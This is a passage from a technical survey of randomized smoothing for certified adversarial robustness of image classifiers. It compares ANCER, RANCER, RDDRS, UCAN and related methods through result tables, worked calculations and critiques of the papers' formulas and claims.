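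The floor in step 5 does not guarantee that the final ellipsoid contains the starting ball, because more noise in some pixels can reduce r and shrink every semi-axis. Suppose σ starts at 0.5 with r = 1.28, which gives a ball of radius 0.64, and that doubling the noise in half of the pixels would reduce r to 1. The proxy radius would rise to 0.71, but the shortest semi-axis would fall to 0.5. With κ = 0, ANCER would count this change as an improvement. The loss in the second term outweighs the gain in the first only if κ is above about 0.48. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that their superset condition does not require the floor, but they keep it because it improved the results.

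In the ANCER paper's own experiments, the superset test succeeded for 83% of CIFAR-10 test images on networks trained as Cohen and colleagues did, meaning that ANCER's certified radius was at least as large as that of both isotropic methods. The share was 73% with SmoothAdv and 50% with MACER, the training method that enlarges the certified radius directly. On ImageNet, it was 94% with Cohen and colleagues' training and 90% with SmoothAdv. For all the other images, at least one isotropic method certified a ball that ANCER's ellipsoid did not contain. By proxy radius, ANCER did at least as well as both isotropic methods on 90% or more of the images in every case except MACER, where the share was 69%.

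### Certifying with fresh noise

The 100 noisy copies in each round only guide the search. To certify the result, ANCER runs the ordinary sampling procedure on new noise with the chosen standard deviations.

Reusing the search samples would make the classifier look more reliable than it is. Suppose twenty noise shapes all have a true p_A of 0.9, and we test each on 100 noisy copies. By luck, the best of the twenty will typically score about 0.95. Using that score, we would compute a gap of 1.64 when the true gap is 1.28, and the region would be too large. The confidence bound is valid only if the choice of noise did not depend on the samples used to compute the bound. A search over thousands of standard deviations can inflate the score far more than a choice among twenty shapes.

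The search also optimizes a different quantity from the one used in certification. The search averages the network's class scores, which change smoothly with the noise, so it can compute a gradient. Certification counts how many noisy copies receive each class, and a count has no useful gradient. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) similarly objects that the method of Alfarra and colleagues optimizes a slightly different function from the one it later uses.

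With fresh samples, a poor search can produce a small region but not an invalid one, as long as the classifier uses the same noise for the altered input. ANCER would choose different noise for that input, so all its results rely on memory-based certification, which stores every certified region and shrinks or rejects new ones that conflict with them.

### Results from 2021 and 2022

Eiras and colleagues compared three choices of noise on the same trained networks: the fixed σ used in training, the per-input isotropic σ, and ANCER. They certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set and 500 ImageNet images. In the table, "Cohen" means a network trained on noisy images using Cohen and colleagues' method. The accuracies are percentages at the given certified radius, which for ANCER is the shortest semi-axis.

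| Data and training | Noise | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Average certified radius | Average proxy radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen | fixed | 86 | 51 | 27 | 14 | 6 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| | per-input isotropic | 82 | 62 | 39 | 24 | 14 | 1.117 | 1.117 |
| | ANCER | 86 | 77 | 53 | 31 | 17 | 1.449 | 1.772 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | fixed | 82 | 55 | 32 | 19 | 9 | 0.834 | 0.834 |
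| | per-input isotropic | 82 | 63 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 1.011 | 1.011 |
| | ANCER | 83 | 73 | 48 | 30 | 17 | 1.224 | 1.573 |
| CIFAR-10, MACER | fixed | 87 | 59 | 37 | 24 | 14 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| | per-input isotropic | 88 | 66 | 40 | 17 | 9 | 1.007 | 1.007 |
| | ANCER | 84 | 67 | 34 | 15 | 11 | 1.136 | 1.481 |
| ImageNet, Cohen | fixed | 70 | 56 | 41 | 31 | 19 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| | per-input isotropic | 71 | 59 | 46 | 36 | 24 | 1.234 | 1.234 |
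| | ANCER | 70 | 70 | 62 | 61 | 42 | 1.810 | 1.981 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv | fixed | 65 | 59 | 44 | 38 | 26 | 1.287 | 1.287 |
| | per-input isotropic | 66 | 62 | 53 | 41 | 32 | 1.428 | 1.428 |
| | ANCER | 66 | 66 | 62 | 58 | 44 | 1.807 | 1.965 |

With Cohen training, ANCER raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 51% to 77% on CIFAR-10 and from 56% to 70% on ImageNet. It outperformed per-input isotropic noise by 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on ImageNet.

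These accuracies describe balls, though, and don't measure volume. ANCER is designed to enlarge the ellipsoid, but the ball inside it also grew, which Eiras and colleagues attribute mainly to a larger gap r. For the Cohen networks on CIFAR-10, the average proxy radius rose by 0.655 over per-input isotropic noise. The larger ball accounts for 0.332 of that increase, or about half. On ImageNet, it accounts for about three quarters. The ellipsoids were only mildly stretched on average, with a proxy radius 22% above the certified radius on CIFAR-10 and 9% above it on ImageNet. But on one SmoothAdv network, the largest standard deviation reached five times the smallest for some images.

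The table also overstates what any single classifier achieved, because Eiras and colleagues trained networks at several noise levels and reported the best results across them. For the Cohen networks on CIFAR-10, ANCER's highest average certified radius with a single network was 1.025, compared with 1.449 in the table. The next table gives the averages for each network.

| CIFAR-10 network | Fixed | Per-input isotropic | ANCER | ANCER proxy radius |
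|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, σ = 0.12 | 0.263 | 0.299 | 0.447 | 0.676 |
| Cohen, σ = 0.25 | 0.402 | 0.440 | 0.656 | 0.873 |
| Cohen, σ = 0.5 | 0.492 | 0.563 | 0.814 | 0.998 |
| Cohen, σ = 1.0 | 0.497 | 0.824 | 1.025 | 1.163 |
| MACER, σ = 0.12 | 0.272 | 0.345 | 0.363 | 0.620 |
| MACER, σ = 0.25 | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.424 | 0.581 |
| MACER, σ = 0.5 | 0.570 | 0.641 | 0.560 | 0.705 |
| MACER, σ = 1.0 | 0.668 | 0.393 | 0.561 | 0.609 |

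The relative gains persist on the Cohen networks, where ANCER's average certified radius was always between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of fixed noise.

On three of the four MACER networks, ANCER's average certified radius was below that of fixed noise. In the pooled MACER results, ANCER had lower plain accuracy than fixed noise and lower certified accuracy at radii 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Eiras and colleagues write that the two per-input methods beat fixed noise "across the board", but this is not true of their own MACER results.

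On the network trained with σ = 1.0, ANCER ended with a smaller average proxy radius than fixed noise (0.609 against 0.668), even though it is designed to maximize volume. This suggests a failed search rather than a flaw in the goal. The isotropic stage had already cut the average radius from 0.668 to 0.393, which a perfect search could not do because it could always keep the original σ. If that stage set σ too high, the floor in step 5 would have prevented ANCER from lowering it.

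### Diamonds instead of ellipsoids

The same procedure works for uniform noise and the ℓ1 norm, where the certified region is a cross-polytope and ANCER adjusts the half-width of the noise in each pixel. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1 was 46% with fixed noise, 58% with per-input isotropic noise and 63% with ANCER. The average certified radii were 0.775, 0.946 and 0.980 respectively, and ANCER's average proxy radius was 1.104.

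The difference between volume and radius is much clearer on ImageNet. Per-input isotropic noise gave an average ℓ1 radius of 0.729 and ANCER gave 0.730, so the worst case barely changed, but ANCER's average proxy radius was 1.513, more than twice as large. On the network trained with the least noise, the certified radius stayed at 0.233 while the proxy radius reached 1.421. Someone who judges certificates by radius would see no reason to use ANCER here, but on Eiras and colleagues' view it is a large improvement because the new regions nearly always contain the old ones. ANCER's certified radius was at least as large as the other methods' for 97% of these images.

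### The cost of fitting noise

Eiras and colleagues measured the average time to certify one image on a single graphics card.

| Network | Fixed | Per-input isotropic | ANCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network (ℓ2) | 1.6 s | 1.8 s | 2.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, larger network (ℓ1) | 7.4 s | 9.5 s | 11.5 s |
| ImageNet | 109.5 s | 136.0 s | 147.0 s |

Eiras and colleagues call the extra time insignificant compared with the gains. That is fair for certification, since ANCER adds only about a third to certification time on ImageNet. But prediction slows down far more. With fixed noise, a system can skip certification and predict in a fraction of a second. ANCER must certify an input before it can return an answer, so each prediction takes the full 147 seconds. Eiras and colleagues therefore recommend it for offline use, where speed does not matter.

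### Later work

Researchers have since developed both stages of the method. For the isotropic stage, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, confirmed that the best σ varies widely across CIFAR-10 test images, even with a single network. They replace the gradient search with a second network that predicts σ. To train it, they try every σ from a short list on each training image and record which one gives the largest radius. Prediction takes about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing, and the method does not need to store earlier inputs. On CIFAR-10, its relative improvement over earlier per-input methods was 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75. The certified regions are balls, so these results support fitting the amount of noise to each input but provide no evidence about volume.

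UCAN keeps noise that varies across pixels. Hong and colleagues offer three ways to generate it. Two of them use neural networks that output a mean and a variance for every pixel, so these two need no separate search for each image. The paper reports volume alongside the certified radius.

*RANCER* (Rumezhak, Eiras and colleagues, 2023) reran ANCER on CIFAR-10 as a baseline for a method that rotates the ellipsoid. The rerun used one network with weights from the original project, and three of the paper's four authors had worked on ANCER, so it is more a check of the code than an independent replication. ANCER's average certified radius was 0.46 and its average proxy radius was 0.72, close to the original figures for the Cohen network with σ = 0.12. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 43%, compared with 1% for fixed noise.

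The isotropic stage did worse in this run than in the original. Its average radius was 0.25, slightly below the 0.27 of fixed noise, and certified accuracy at radius 0.25 fell from 56% to 38%. ANCER starts from the σ that this stage chooses and still reached 75% at that radius, so here the second stage more than recovered the loss. On the MACER network with σ = 1.0, it had recovered only part of it.

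## Rotated ellipsoids from full covariance matrices

ANCER's diagonal covariance matrix can stretch an ellipsoid only along the pixel axes, while a full matrix can stretch it in any direction. Two methods, RDDRS (2022) and RANCER (2023), fit a full matrix to each input. In tests on handwritten digits for RDDRS and CIFAR-10 for RANCER, both mostly certified larger regions than ANCER but needed far more computation.

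### Safe directions that mix pixels

Suppose a classifier ignores the overall brightness of an image. One of its safe directions then changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image equally. With diagonal noise, the variance in that direction is the average of the variances of the individual values. ANCER can therefore stretch the ellipsoid toward brighter and darker images only by adding noise to individual values, which also adds noise in directions where the classifier is fragile.

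Real networks seem to be insensitive to certain patterns that span many pixels. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) measured the distance to the decision boundary when only patterns of a given spatial frequency may change. A low-frequency pattern varies slowly across the image, while a high-frequency pattern alternates from pixel to pixel. On ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the boundary was close in low-frequency directions and far away in high-frequency ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances were more even across frequencies.

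In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), networks trained for certification with three different methods had average certified radii below 0.3 on images with an added low- or medium-frequency pattern, and much larger radii when the pattern had a high frequency.

A diagonal covariance matrix cannot reproduce noise made of such patterns. If wave patterns cover the whole image and can start at any position, every pixel has the same variance, so dropping the covariances leaves isotropic noise, as it did for the diagonal boundary in two dimensions.

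A full matrix is hard to use because of its size. A rotation of 3,072 axes has 3,072² entries, or about 9.4 million, which take up 38 megabytes at four bytes per entry. Memory-based certification has to store a rotation for every input it has certified, which comes to 377 gigabytes for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

### The certificate after a rotation

Any covariance matrix can be written as Σ = UDUᵀ. The columns of U are the ellipsoid's axes, and D is a diagonal matrix that lists the variance of the noise along each axis. To sample the noise, we draw an independent value for each axis and multiply the result by U. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class at x + δ for every perturbation δ with

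√(δᵀUD⁻¹Uᵀδ) ≤ r.

This is the earlier ellipsoid theorem with Σ written out, and Uᵀδ is the perturbation expressed in the rotated axes. *Robust Adaptation of Foundation Models with Black-Box Visual Prompting* (2024) later derived a full-covariance radius again, to analyze learned prompts added to images.

The RANCER paper gives the condition without U, as √(δᵀD⁻¹δ) ≤ r. This is correct only if δ is expressed in the rotated axes. If δ is in ordinary pixel values, the formula can certify a perturbation that changes the answer. For example, r = 1 for the diagonal boundary at distance 1, with a standard deviation of 1 across the boundary and 10 along it. A change of 5 in the second pixel alone can move the input 3.5 toward the boundary, well past it. The correct stretched length of this change is 3.6, which is outside the certified region, but the printed formula gives 0.5, which is inside it.

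The slip does not affect the sizes the paper reports, because the volume and the shortest semi-axis depend only on r and D and do not change under rotation.

### How RANCER chooses its axes

Rumezhak and colleagues considered searching for U directly but judged that it would take too much computation. RANCER instead takes the axes from the curvature of the network's loss. The loss measures how badly the network's scores fit a given class. The procedure for one input is as follows.

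1. Compute the Hessian of the loss at the input. This is the matrix of all second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
2. Use the Hessian's eigenvectors as the axes, and keep them fixed from here on.
3. Give every axis the same standard deviation, namely the best isotropic σ from the method of Alfarra and colleagues.
4. Draw noise with these standard deviations, rotate it with U, add it to the input and average the network's scores.
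5. Compute the proxy radius and adjust the standard deviations in the direction that increases it.
6. Move any standard deviation that has left a fixed range around σ back to the edge of that range.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6, then certify the input with the final noise.

The search in steps 4 to 6 adjusts only 3,072 numbers, as in ANCER. Besides the rotation, it differs from ANCER's search in that the printed objective contains only the proxy radius, without ANCER's reward for a long shortest axis. A standard deviation may also fall somewhat below its starting value, while ANCER always raises it back to that value.

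The Hessian has 9.4 million entries, but at almost every input at most ten of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The experiments used ResNet-18, whose ten class scores are piecewise linear functions of the image and so have no curvature except where two pieces meet. All the curvature in the loss therefore comes from the last step, which turns the ten scores into one number. The remaining axes, more than 3,000, are an arbitrary choice among directions with zero curvature.

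### Which directions should get more noise

The paper gives conflicting accounts of what the eigenvectors mean. It starts from *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018), which links high curvature to low robustness. That work found that only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian are large, and that the direction in which the loss rises fastest lines up well with the most curved direction. Rumezhak and colleagues conclude in their text that the noise should be strongest along the high-curvature axes, because the classifier is fragile there and needs more smoothing.

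Their two-dimensional illustration shows the opposite. The loss forms a valley around the input, and they describe the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue as a safe direction in which the ellipsoid can grow. But the safe direction runs along the valley floor, where the loss curves least. Eiras and colleagues' pictures of a CIFAR-10 image also show that the ellipsoid gains where the curvature is low.

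A short calculation supports the pictures. Suppose the loss is lowest at the input and rises by ½hd² at distance d in a direction with curvature h. If the prediction changes once the loss has risen by t, the decision boundary is at distance √(2t/h). If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, its boundary is therefore 10 times closer, so the best ellipsoid is shorter in that direction and the noise along it should be weaker.

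The mistaken explanation barely affects the method, because RANCER never uses the eigenvalues after step 2. All axes start with equal noise, and the search lengthens whichever ones increase the volume. Rumezhak and colleagues also tried setting the noise from the eigenvalues, both as the final values and as a starting point for the search. Both versions added too much noise and gave worse results. That fits the calculation, but the excess noise could have come from the overall scale of the eigenvalues rather than their order. Rumezhak and colleagues do not report which axes grew on CIFAR-10, so the question remains open for real images.

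### RANCER's results

Rumezhak and colleagues compared RANCER with ANCER on the same CIFAR-10 network. The accuracies below are percentages at each radius.

| Method | Measure | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCER | certified radius | 75 | 43 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 0.46 |
| RANCER | certified radius | 81 | 48 | 28 | 11 | 1 | 0.53 |
| ANCER | proxy radius | 77 | 64 | 45 | 29 | 17 | 0.72 |
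| RANCER | proxy radius | 82 | 68 | 48 | 36 | 21 | 0.80 |

RANCER was ahead at every radius in the table. (The paper's text gives 82% instead of 81% for the certified accuracy at radius 0.25.)

The underlying network was weak, certifying just 1% of images at radius 0.5 with fixed isotropic noise. These numbers, including RANCER's 48%, can therefore be compared only with each other and not with the higher figures in the ANCER paper.

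The table gives only modest support for the idea that rotation lets an ellipsoid stretch farther into safe space, which should have increased the proxy radius more than the certified radius. The average proxy radius rose by 11% and the average certified radius by 15%, so the rotated ellipsoids were, on average, slightly rounder than ANCER's. Part of the gain may come from RANCER's other changes. In particular, ANCER cannot lower a σ that the isotropic stage set too high, and that stage did badly on this network. Running RANCER's search along the ordinary pixel axes would separate the effect of rotation from that of the other changes, but the paper does not include that test.

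RANCER took 19.1 seconds per image, ANCER took 7.65 and fixed noise took 4.2 on the same graphics card. The Hessian also needs so much memory that Rumezhak and colleagues could process at most 4 images at a time, compared with 128 for ANCER. Checking whether two stored regions overlap is also slower when the ellipsoids are rotated.

### Searching over the whole matrix

RDDRS optimizes the directions and lengths of the ellipsoid's axes together. Labarbarie, Hajri and Arnaudon (2022) start from an invariance argument in *Riemannian data-dependent randomized smoothing for neural networks certification*. If we rotate every input in pixel space and adjust the network to give the same answers as before, the classification problem is unchanged, so the certified region should rotate with the inputs. A ball does, as does the best ellipsoid from a full covariance matrix, but ANCER's ellipsoid does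 not because its axes must stay aligned with the pixel axes.

The argument shows that ANCER's results depend on the choice of coordinates, but not that pixel coordinates are a bad choice. A rotation in pixel space mixes the values of different pixels instead of turning the picture, and nobody receives images mixed in this way. Experiments are needed to determine whether real safe directions follow the pixel axes.

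RDDRS keeps ANCER's objective but searches over all symmetric positive definite matrices. An ordinary gradient step can leave this set. With a single variance of 1, for example, a step of −1.5 would give −0.5, which is not a possible variance. Labarbarie and colleagues treat the set as a curved space and follow its shortest paths, using a formula called the exponential map. From a positive definite matrix Y and a step Δ, the new matrix is

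Y^½ exp(Y^(−½)ΔY^(−½)) Y^½,

where exp is the matrix exponential. For the single variance this gives 1 × e^(−1.5) = 0.22, and the result is positive for every possible step. In this space, distance depends on ratios, so going from 1 to 2 is as far as going from 10 to 20.

The search needs many noisy copies because each one adds to the gradient a matrix built from only two vectors, the noise and the network's slope at that copy. ANCER's 100 copies per round could therefore cover at most 200 directions. Labarbarie and colleagues used 20,000 per round and found that repeated runs then gave almost the same results.

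They tested RDDRS on the whole MNIST test set, where each image has 784 pixels and the matrix has about 615,000 entries. They trained networks with σ of 0.12, 0.25 and 0.5 and plotted certified accuracy against proxy radius. RDDRS had higher certified accuracy than ANCER and both isotropic methods at almost all radii. Its lead grew with σ and was largest at proxy radii above 3. The exception was at small radii with σ = 0.12, where ANCER did slightly better.

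This is weaker evidence than it looks. The curves show only volume, not whether the shortest axis grew or shrank. ANCER also ran with its usual weight of 2 on the shortest axis, while RDDRS used a weight of 0.000001 and so effectively optimized volume alone. Labarbarie and colleagues report that this weight had little effect on how their own search converged, but they do not show ANCER without it.

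The absolute sizes are also uncertain, because the paper's formula for r omits the factor of ½ that the isotropic formula includes. If the curves follow the formula for r, they show ANCER's and RDDRS's regions at twice their proven size. The paper also does not describe a step for resolving conflicts between the regions of different images.

Labarbarie and colleagues expect the method to remain feasible on CIFAR-10 but call ImageNet very challenging. The computation needed for a matrix exponential grows roughly with the cube of the number of dimensions. Compared with MNIST, one step would therefore take about 60 times as much computation on CIFAR-10 and about 7 million times as much on ImageNet.

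### Cheaper structures

A low-rank matrix avoids most of this overhead by putting noise in only a limited number of directions. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds the principal components of the images, the directions in which they vary most. The classifier first discards everything outside the leading components, and the smoothing noise is isotropic within them. Changes in the discarded directions never reach the network, so only the permitted range of pixel values limits the certified region in those directions.

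The paper compared the median certified volume of projected smoothing with that of a generous version of ANCER, which received full credit for noise fitted to each image. Projected smoothing's volume was larger by 706 orders of magnitude on CIFAR-10 and by 2,453 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs with the same dimensions as CIFAR-10 images. Because the images have 3,072 dimensions, these differences correspond to proxy radii only about 1.7 and 6.3 times as large. The radii within the retained directions were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, and the paper attributes the gain to the directions with little variance.

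*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* fits a low-rank covariance matrix to each input without searching over candidate matrices. It finds the 500 most similar training images, computes their principal components and adds noise along each component in proportion to the neighbors' spread along it. For a face photograph with about 150,000 values, the low-rank matrix takes 0.3% of the storage of a full matrix.

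This method adds noise only in the 499 or so directions that the neighbors span. Unlike projected smoothing, it does not remove changes in the other directions, so the certified region is a flat ellipsoid with no extent in those directions, and the certified radius in the full pixel space is zero.

A test on 100 face photographs separated the effect of choosing the noise directions from the effect of scaling the noise along them. The task was to tell whether the person was smiling, and all three kinds of noise had the same average squared length. At the noise setting σ = 1, isotropic noise over all directions gave a certified accuracy of 47%. Equal noise within the neighbors' directions gave 82%, and noise scaled to the neighbors' spread along those directions gave 86%. Nearly all of the gain came from restricting the noise to these directions, and scaling it added four photographs to the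 certified total. Certified accuracy here counts every correct answer with a certificate of any size, so it does not measure how large the certified regions are.

The method is not always faster than RANCER. In the experimental setup, certifying one photograph with 500 neighbors and only 100 noisy copies took between 21 and 236 seconds, depending mostly on how long the neighbor search took.

Frequency patterns also avoid the need to store a rotation, because a fixed formula gives the axes for every image. *DeformRS* (2021) uses them to certify classifiers against smooth warping of an image. It represents each pixel's movement with a two-by-two set of low-frequency cosine waves and adds noise to the strengths of those waves. The certified region is a ball in the space of these strengths, so it covers warps made of the chosen waves but not changes to pixel values.

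## The case for judging by the shortest axis

An attacker who may change an image in any way up to a fixed ℓ2 length can choose the direction in which the certified ellipsoid is shortest, so a large volume does not guarantee robustness to this attacker. Suppose the certified region is an ellipse with semi-axes of 0.32 and 1.28, and the attacker may move the image by up to 0.5. The certificate covers a move of 0.5 along the longer axis, but the attacker can move 0.5 along the shorter axis instead. That move leaves the region, so the certificate does not guarantee that the attack will fail.

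To rule out every attack of length 0.5, the region must contain the whole disk of radius 0.5, so its shortest semi-axis must be at least 0.5. Stretching the long axis from 1.28 to 1,000 would multiply the area by almost 800 without changing whether the region contains that disk.

This argument doesn't depend on which perturbations are common. An attacker who knows Σ knows where the certificate is weakest, which for diagonal noise is the pixel with the least noise. In Eiras and colleagues' examples, ANCER generally put the strongest noise on the background, so the certified region was shortest along the object's pixels, where a change is most likely to alter the class.

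In Hong and Hong's method, a small neural network, trained together with the classifier, chooses a standard deviation and an offset for every pixel of each image. The certified radius depends only on r and the smallest standard deviation, so the training loss constrains only that smallest value. At a certified accuracy of 20%, Hong and Hong report that the radius rises from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet. But the network would choose different noise for an altered image, so the theorem alone does not show that a deployed classifier is stable out to these radii.

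Hong and colleagues' later UCAN paper describes the proxy radius as an auxiliary measure of the region's size, not a formal guarantee. Although the ellipsoid itself is a formal guarantee, its volume alone is not, because a region with a proxy radius of 0.64 may be arbitrarily thin in some direction.

Their formula for certified accuracy by volume counts an image only if the answer is right for every perturbation up to the size of the proxy radius, which the ellipsoid does not guarantee. The ellipse above has a proxy radius of 0.64, but a change of 0.4 along its short axis falls outside it. Their algorithm returns the proxy radius itself, so the error affects how readers interpret the results but not the numbers.

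### Isotropic noise plus extra noise

ANCER's inscribed balls were larger on average than the balls from fixed isotropic noise on most of the networks tested. It is not obvious how shaped noise could help when only the inscribed ball counts, but splitting the noise into two parts shows where such a gain can come from.

Let s be the smallest standard deviation of the noise in any direction, so that every variance is at least s². Gaussian noise with covariance Σ then has the same distribution as the sum of two independent Gaussian noises, with covariance matrices

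s²I and Σ − s²I,

where I is the identity matrix. The first part is isotropic. The second is the extra noise, and it is a valid Gaussian noise because no direction has a variance below s². With standard deviations of 0.25 and 1 in a two-pixel image, the isotropic part has a standard deviation of 0.25 in both pixels. The extra part has 0 in the first pixel and √(1 − 0.0625) = 0.97 in the second.

We can treat the extra noise as part of the base classifier. Let f̃ be the classifier that adds this noise to its input and then runs f. Smoothing f̃ with isotropic noise of strength s gives the same class probabilities as smoothing f with the shaped noise, so both produce the same g. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues also holds for randomized base classifiers, so applying it to f̃ certifies a ball of radius s·r, the length of the ellipsoid's shortest semi-axis.

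The ball inside the ellipsoid is therefore the ordinary isotropic certificate of a base classifier that already averages over the extra noise, and it does not depend on the ellipsoid theorem. A larger ball requires a larger s or a larger r, and once s is fixed, the shape of the noise affects the ball only by changing f's outputs. An offset in the noise works the same way, since f with shifted inputs is another base classifier. Anyone who judges by the shortest axis should therefore compare shaped noise with other ways of improving the base classifier, such as better training.

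### When extra noise helps

The extra noise replaces the class probability at the input with an average over the points around it, so r rises only if that average is higher. With a single flat boundary, it is never higher for a correctly classified input. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, extra noise parallel to the boundary leaves p_A unchanged, and extra noise across it lowers p_A.

Extra noise can help an input that lies in a small region that f misclassifies. Suppose f returns the right class everywhere to the left of a vertical line 1 unit to the right of the input, except in a horizontal stripe of height 1 centered on the input. With isotropic noise of σ = 0.5, only 31% of the noisy copies get the right class, so g is wrong. If we raise the vertical standard deviation to 5, most copies fall outside the stripe and 90% get the right class. The certified disk then has a radius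 of 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

Stronger isotropic noise also moves the copies out of the stripe, but it pushes more of them across the vertical line, and the radius stays below 0.5 for every σ. So shaped noise can certify a larger ball than any isotropic noise can on the same f.

If r does not rise, shaping the noise at a fixed overall strength only shrinks the ball. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind for inputs that the smoothed classifier barely gets right. Among noise distributions whose level sets (surfaces of equal probability density) enclose the same volumes, the best against an ℓ2 attacker is the one whose level sets are spheres.

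For Gaussian noise, this holds at any level of confidence because fixing those volumes fixes the geometric mean of the standard deviations, and the smallest standard deviation can't exceed that mean.

### Why ANCER's balls grew

ANCER fits the decomposition because it keeps every standard deviation at or above the isotropic σ it starts from. Its noise is therefore the best isotropic noise it found for each image plus some extra noise.

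In an appendix, Eiras and colleagues consider two explanations for why optimizing for volume also enlarged the ball. They write the ball's radius as the smallest standard deviation times the gap r. Shaped noise may increase r, or the isotropic search may have stopped too early, so that ANCER's 100 additional rounds increased the smallest standard deviation.

To decide between these, they took a CIFAR-10 network trained with SmoothAdv at σ = 0.25 and ran the isotropic search for 100 more rounds. Across the test images, the isotropic σ then had a similar distribution to ANCER's smallest standard deviation, but ANCER's gaps were much larger. They conclude that the gap is the main source of the improvement, and that ANCER's noise is better aligned with the decision boundaries, which makes the smoothed classifier more confident.

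The measurement agrees with the decomposition, but alignment does not fully explain it. If s is about the same, the larger gap must come from averaging over the extra noise. Noise parallel to a flat boundary does no harm, but it leaves r unchanged, so r can rise only if the boundary curves or the image lies in a small misclassified region.

Training may also contribute, because a network trained with one strength of noise may be less accurate under weaker noise, and the extra noise could bring the copies closer to its training images. Eiras and colleagues did not test these possibilities separately. Moving the same amounts of extra noise to randomly chosen pixels would have shown whether its placement matters. They also compared whole distributions on one network rather than the two factors for each image.

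### One noise map for every image

UCAN includes two ways to shape the noise independently of the input. The first is a preset pattern with the least noise at the center of the image, where the object usually is. The noise multiplier grows with the squared distance from the center, and Hong and colleagues tried measuring this distance in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They rescaled each pattern so that the standard deviations averaged about 1 and compared it with isotropic noise of σ = 1.

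The second is a noise map learned once for each dataset. A five-layer network, trained together with the classifier, takes a constant input and outputs a standard deviation and an offset for every pixel. The loss rewards correct answers on noisy images, along with either a high average standard deviation, if the goal is volume, or a high minimum, if the goal is the certified radius.

Measured by proxy radius, both methods raised certified accuracy, and the learned map raised it strongly. On MNIST, the learned map reached proxy radii of up to 6, well above 3.8, the largest radius that sampling allows for isotropic noise with σ = 1. Measured by certified radius, the learned map improved accuracy only modestly. The preset patterns improved it slightly at best, and lowered it on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Hong and colleagues describe the improvement by proxy radius as moderate for both methods. The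 generator apparently found no fixed region of important pixels there, because the photographs vary too much.

Keeping the average standard deviation fixed accounts for much of the difference between the two measures. For example, if the standard deviation is proportional to 1 + a² + b², where a and b run from −1 to 1 across the image, rescaling it to an average of 1 makes it 0.6 at the center and 1.8 in the corners. The value of r would then have to rise by 67% to match the certified radius of isotropic noise, but by only 3% to match its proxy radius, because the geometric mean of the standard deviations is still 0.97.

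Hong and colleagues explain the learned map's results in a similar way. Weak noise on important pixels makes the classifier more accurate, and strong noise elsewhere brings the average noise level back up. The smallest noise level stays low, so the certified radius loses part of what it gains from better accuracy.

The experiment supports the worst-case view, but it does not isolate the effect of the noise's shape on the ball. By the decomposition, the pattern in the illustration is isotropic noise with σ = 0.6 plus extra noise toward the borders. Testing whether the extra noise enlarges the ball would require comparing the pattern with isotropic noise of σ = 0.6, not σ = 1. The learned map's modest gain in radius could also come from its offsets or the jointly trained classifier.

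ANCER's averaged noise, shared by all images, also produced smaller certified balls than isotropic noise. In UCAN's experiments, only noise fitted to each input clearly raised accuracy by both measures.

### An attacker who changes every pixel

The shortest axis is the right measure only for an ℓ2 attacker. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, call the ℓ∞ limit the most standard one, with 8 or 16 of 255 brightness steps allowed in every pixel. Against diagonal noise, such an attacker's best move is to change all pixels by the full amount ε. An ellipsoid in d dimensions covers this if

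ε ≤ r / √(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_d²).

Against an ℓ∞ attacker, one small standard deviation barely lowers the certified radius ε. If one of 3,072 standard deviations is 0.1 and the rest are 1, ε is only 1.6% lower than if all were 1. UCAN's list of certified radii uses the smallest standard deviation for ℓ∞ attackers too. The resulting radius is valid, but in this example it is about a tenth of what the ellipsoid allows.

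The number of pixels is a more serious obstacle. Changing every pixel by ε gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε√d, so isotropic Gaussian noise certifies such changes only up to ε = σr/√d. With σ = 1 and p_A = 0.9, this limit is 5.9 brightness steps for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet.

No ellipsoid avoids the factor √d in the certified ε. If an attacker changes every pixel by ε with random signs, the average of δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is ε² times the sum of the reciprocals of Σ's eigenvalues. That sum is at least d² divided by the total variance. Some choice of signs gives at least the average, so the certified ε is at most rσ̄/√d, where σ̄² is the average variance per pixel. This holds for full covariance matrices as well as diagonal ones. Isotropic noise is therefore the best Gaussian noise against this attacker for a given r and total variance.

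### Can other noise escape the limit?

Three papers from 2020 examined whether any other kind of noise could certify larger ℓ∞ radii. They differ in how much they restrict the noise.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, considered noise drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution for every pixel. Their proof uses a base classifier that depends only on the sum of the pixel values. If the attacker raises every pixel by ε, the sum moves by εd. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent noises partly cancel. The largest ℓ∞ radius that holds for all base classifiers is therefore at most

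σ/(2√2·√d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

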